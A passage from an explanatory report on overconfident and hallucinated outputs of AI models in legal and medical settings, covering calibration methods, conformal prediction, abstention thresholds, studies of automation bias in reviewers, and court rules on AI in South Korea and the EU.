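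### Tuning that improves calibration

Tuning can make a model better calibrated if the training targets reflect its uncertainty. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer each training question several times, then tuned it to state a confidence based on how consistent its answers were. Its stated confidence became better calibrated on new questions from the same field and from other fields, while its accuracy hardly changed. However, with this method, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would learn to state high confidence in it.

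*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) used a training objective that accounts for calibration. This cut the ECE of a version of Llama 3.1 8B from 19.5 to 2.4 points on questions from the datasets used in training, and from 12.1 to 6.9 on a different dataset, with slightly higher accuracy on both. Wang and colleagues got similar results by discouraging certainty only on examples that the model already knew. Their best version was trained on OpenBookQA alone, but its ECE on psychology questions fell from 23.4 to 9.5 points. Its ECE was 7.3 points on OpenBookQA and lower than that on five of the six unfamiliar question sets. So calibration gains from tuning can carry over to new material.

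### Error rates of legal AI tools

The best-known confident errors in law are invented citations, which are a different problem from wrong predictions. A lawyer can check a citation before filing a brief, but a forecast about a pending appeal can't be checked until the court rules. A tuned model that answers with a single letter can't invent a case, though it can still mislabel an opinion or forecast the wrong winner. The error rates of legal research tools therefore don't measure how often such a model makes these mistakes.

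Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial tools that search a legal database and give the results to a language model. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the answer's claims. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

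Many of these errors are harder to notice than an invented case. Lexis+ AI, for example, presented the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The answer linked to a real and still valid case that had described the old standard. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check whether an authority supports the exact claim for the relevant place, date and type of proceeding, because a citation can be real without doing so.

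These figures describe products from 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying them to current versions. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) provides newer figures for eight systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four language models. In tests on EU data protection law and a national civil code, the share of answers with at least one claim unsupported by the evidence ranged from 8.3% for a system using GPT-5 to 48.3% for one using Llama 3.1 8B.

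Long answers can often contain an error even when the error rate per claim is low. On data protection law, the best GPT-5 system made about 18 claims per answer, and 1.5% of its claims were unsupported. If errors were independent, about 24% of its answers (1 − 0.985¹⁸) would contain at least one unsupported claim. The actual figure was 20.1%.

Das and colleagues also report a strict rate that counts only claims the evidence contradicts, but those figures are hard to interpret. For the same GPT-5 system on the civil code, the strict rate was 16.6% and the broad rate was 8.3%, even though the broad rate is supposed to include contradicted claims too.

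Newer models still invent citations. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. In that test, GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. The paper also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker can't show whether the tools are getting worse, because it doesn't record how many filings used AI without a problem. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) adds that the existing studies test different tasks and each covers particular tools at one point in time.

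Using AI to catch these errors creates further work. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted citation errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, running as an agent that could take several steps to check each excerpt, found 84.4% of the errors but had an F1 score of only 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer who used it would spend much of the time checking correct citations.

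## Ways to limit confident errors in high-stakes use

Some safeguards adjust a model's stated confidence so that people can see which predictions to doubt, and others pass doubtful cases to a person. Most do not correct the model's mistakes. Almost all need labelled cases from the court or hospital where the model will be used.

### Temperature scaling

Before a model gives a probability for each possible answer, it computes a score for each, written z. The probability of answer k is

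p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. To choose it, a developer takes labelled cases from outside the training set and finds the value of T that gives the lowest average loss on them. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that this single number could remove much of the overconfidence of neural networks.

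With two possible outcomes, the temperature T divides the logarithm of the odds. If a model is 95% confident in every prediction but right only 80% of the time, its odds are 19 to 1 when they should be 4 to 1, so the best temperature is log 19 / log 4, or about 2.1. This lowers the confidence of every prediction to 80%, but the same predictions are still wrong, and the new probabilities don't help identify them.

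In a second court, the same model might be right on only 60% of the cases to which it gives 95% confidence. The correct temperature there would be about 7, and the temperature from the first court would lower the confidence only to 80%. The Llama model that Wang and colleagues tuned on science questions was just as confident about psychology, where it was less accurate. A temperature that corrected its confidence in science would leave its confidence in psychology more than ten percentage points too high.

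Temperature scaling can't correct a wrong base rate. A prediction of 50% stays at 50% whatever the temperature, even in a court where few appeals succeed.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Run the model on n labelled calibration cases and record a score for each, equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome.
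2. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new case, include every outcome with a probability of at least 1 − q.

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true outcome) ≥ 1 − α

With 499 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, q is the 450th-lowest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 500 positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than q. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

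The argument fails if the new case comes from another court or follows a change in the law, because its score may then tend to be higher than the others. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so the error rate can be much higher among sets that give a single answer. Suppose that 60% of the sets contain both "appeal succeeds" and "appeal fails". Those sets can't be wrong, so if 10% of all sets miss the true outcome, the errors are all among the 40% that give a single answer. A quarter of those answers are then wrong, whereas a lawyer might assume that only 10% are.

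Coverage may also be much lower for rare outcomes. If a fifth of appeals succeed, a method that covers every failed appeal and only half of the successful ones still reaches 90% coverage overall. Calibrating separately for each outcome fixes this, but a set of 500 labelled appeals would contain only about 100 successful ones to calibrate on.

### Tuning a model to report its uncertainty

A developer can also train a model to estimate its own chance of being right. Usually, the developer has the model answer questions with known answers, marks each response right or wrong, and then tunes the model to predict the marks.

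Results on unfamiliar subjects are encouraging but incomplete. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. The skill partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the models' probabilities on those tasks were often poorly calibrated. Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat methods without such training, and that the resulting estimates generalised well to new questions. The tuning method Wang and colleagues used to discourage unwarranted certainty also improved calibration on unfamiliar subjects.

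None of these experiments used court outcomes. A model can learn which questions it tends to get wrong in its training field, but it cannot learn from those examples that another country has a different time limit for suing.

### When to refer a case to a person

Abstention means that a model declines to predict and passes the case to a person. Whether this is worthwhile depends on two costs. Let r be the cost of a referral, e the cost of a wrong prediction and p the probability that the model's prediction is right. A prediction then has an expected cost of (1 − p)e, so the model should predict only if

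(1 − p)e < r, or equivalently p > 1 − r/e

If a referral counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 20, the model should refer any case where its confidence is below 1 − 1/20, or 95%. This assumes that the person always gets the answer right. If people are wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss from a referral is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, and the threshold falls to 1 − 3/20, or 85%.

The rule fails if the model is overconfident. Suppose a model is right on 98% of 600 easy cases and 75% of 400 hard ones. A calibrated version gives a confidence of 98% on the easy cases and 75% on the hard ones, while an overconfident version gives 98% on all 1,000 cases.

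| Policy for 1,000 cases | Wrong predictions | Referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer every case | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Calibrated model with a 95% threshold | 12 | 400 | 640 |
| Overconfident model with a 95% threshold | 112 | 0 | 2,240 |

The overconfident model makes the same predictions as the calibrated one would if forced to answer, but it never abstains. Using it costs more than twice as much as having people decide every case.

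A well-calibrated model may abstain so often that it saves little work. The classifier that Lera and colleagues built for American civil cases assigned more than 90% probability to a win or a loss in only about one document in twenty. A law firm that required 95% probability would get a forecast of a win or a loss even less often.

A model may need different confidence thresholds for different answers, because some errors are worse than others. If missing a tumour is 100 times as bad as referring the case, and an unnecessary scan is twice as bad as referring it, the model should report "no tumour" only above 99% confidence but can report "tumour" above 50%. It is hard to agree on how bad each error is in criminal justice, where one error jails someone who would not have reoffended and the other releases someone who does. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk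 scores in criminal courts, argues that choosing the threshold is therefore a normative question that data can't settle.

### Testing the model where it will work

Before using a model, a court or hospital can test it on a few hundred of its own recent cases. The inputs should be the documents staff will have when they need the prediction, and the cases should be newer than the model's training data. Local experts should label the cases without seeing the model's answers. Cases used to choose a temperature or threshold should not be reused in the test, because the model will look better calibrated on the cases used to set its temperature.

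The results will be uncertain even with careful labelling. For an accuracy a measured on n cases, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

An accuracy of 85% on 400 cases has a margin of error of 3.5 points. For a subgroup of 40, such as patients over 80 or appellants without a lawyer, the margin is 11 points. A test of this size can reveal a severe failure in a small group but not a moderate one, so the groups that matter most may need extra cases.

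A model's confident predictions need a separate check. To be 95% sure that fewer than one in twenty of them are wrong, a hospital needs to check 59 and find no errors, or check 153 and find at most three. If the model is confident about only a tenth of cases, the hospital needs nearly 600 cases to get 59 confident predictions.

Published results are a poor substitute for a local test. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine risk scores used in sentencing. The review measured how often a score ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, where guessing would give 0.5. Results ranged from 0.42 to 0.82 across all studies, and from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. Very few of the validation studies reported calibration.

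### Whether reviewers catch confident errors

Many organisations rely on a person to check each prediction. Experiments with doctors suggest that this often fails when the prediction is wrong. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors chose the right main diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Because only half of their cases had bad advice, the drop on those cases was probably much larger than the average drop.

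Experience helps people catch wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
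|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the difference arose because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, so the table doesn't show how much worse they did than they would have alone. Wrong suggestions were also more common than they would be with a good product.

Showing evidence for a prediction can make people more likely to accept it when it is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then see a language model's answer with its sources. Overall, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was right and the model wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 where a source did seem to support it.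 These numbers are small, and doctors who found an answer convincing may also have read its sources more generously. *AI Consilium* (2026) also cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not prevent it.

People may not notice how much a recommendation influences them. In an experiment described in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026), 50 people trained in causal inference used Claude to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. Coin flips determined which options Claude recommended. Participants followed 86% of the recommendations, but only 15% of participants mentioned Claude as an influence when asked how they had decided. The choices were matters of judgement, so following Claude was not necessarily a mistake, and people who knew farming might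 have been harder to sway.

Judges have been less deferential, at least towards older tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review found only one randomised field trial, in which US judges received a simple risk score before deciding on pretrial release. The judges followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, and their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score. The review found no sign of over-reliance in the wider evidence, and in one study the influence of such scores declined over time. But the trial had no planted errors, so it can't show whether judges would have caught them. A risk score also lacks the fluent explanation that a language model can write. According to the R Street Institute, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings with AI-generated errors after litigants, not the judges, noticed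 invented quotes and misstated case outcomes.

Public trust in a review doesn't show whether the review works. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to rate the fairness of bail, sentencing and arbitration decisions. Participants rated decisions made by an algorithm alone as less fair than human decisions, but this difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally.

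To make reviews more effective, organisations can ask reviewers to write down their own view before they see the prediction, since wrong advice seems to do more harm when it comes first. This is only a partial solution, because the dermatologists also answered first and still gave up many correct answers. A hospital can also plant known errors among the predictions, count how many its reviewers catch, and remove the rest before they affect a patient. Because an abstention rule sends only doubtful cases to people, somebody should also regularly review a random sample of the confident ones to look for errors.

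### Court rules in South Korea and the EU

South Korea's courts plan to use AI for some of the decisions where confident errors would do the most harm. In August 2025, a judicial advisory committee recommended that AI support sentencing in stages, provided it was verified for fairness and reliability and judges made the final review, according to MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* (2025). In December 2025, the Supreme Court adopted a Judicial AI Roadmap whose tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. The courts began piloting a more limited system in February 2026, which Financial News' *AI to Assist Judges"... Court Pilots AI Trial Support System* (2026) describes as a tool for finding and reviewing legal materials.

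In *Governing adjudication with AI*, Choi and Oh (2026) argue that Korean research isn't ready for the roadmap's harder tasks. They found no Korean study of judgment prediction written jointly by an engineer and a jurist, and no legal analysis that evaluated a Korean model. They propose separate predictions for guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence. This would at least let a model predict an acquittal, an outcome almost entirely absent from the Chinese charge-prediction datasets. They also want controlled access to court data and simple, interpretable models in place before any deployment.

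The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if a court uses it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, fall outside this category, as do forecasting tools that law firms use to advise clients. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data and state how accurate the system is. They must also design the system so that its overseers can override its output and remain aware of the danger of relying on it too much.

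These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for this category to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review explains. The delay covers both the companies that provide such systems and the organisations that use them (Data Protection Report, 2026). For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Act already requires organisations to support AI literacy among their staff, and since February 2025 it has banned predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime.

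The California Senate passed a bill in January 2026 that would bar judges from delegating decisions to AI. None of these rules sets a maximum rate of confident errors, so each court still has to choose its own.

### Court backlogs and the objection to forecasting

Some critics object to predicting court judgments even if the predictions are accurate and well calibrated. The legal scholar Christopher Markou argues that law depends on people acting first and a court judging them later, with public reasons. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Markou on Judged in Advance* (2026), his core argument is that forecasts reverse this order once lawyers use them to select cases, settle disputes and plan strategy.

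Suppose a model gives a worker's novel claim a 10% chance of winning. If no lawyer will take the case, no court hears it and it cannot change the law. Later models then train on a record without such cases, which may make the claim look even weaker.

Lawyers have always turned down cases they expected to lose, but because they disagree with one another, a client whom one firm rejects can try another. If most firms used the same model, a single confident error could leave a client with no firm willing to take the case. In France, it has been a crime since 2019 to reuse judges' names from published decisions to analyse or predict how they rule.

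The case for using AI in courts is strongest where people wait years for a decision. Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024 and has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the EU. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training on how to use it, the assistant with only general training, or no assistant. Districts with a typical share of judges trained to use the assistant resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% above the average. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests the extra speed did not make decisions worse.

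The judges mainly used the assistant for legal research and drafting, so these results are not evidence about outcome prediction. The targeted training also steered judges away from open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to check, and towards tasks such as improving or summarising text.

The evidence for prediction itself comes mostly from simulations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following an algorithm's advice on pretrial release could reduce crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. The later field trial, which used a simpler score, found no such benefit. Forecasts could also shorten backlogs by leading more parties to settle early, but Markou objects to this change, among others.
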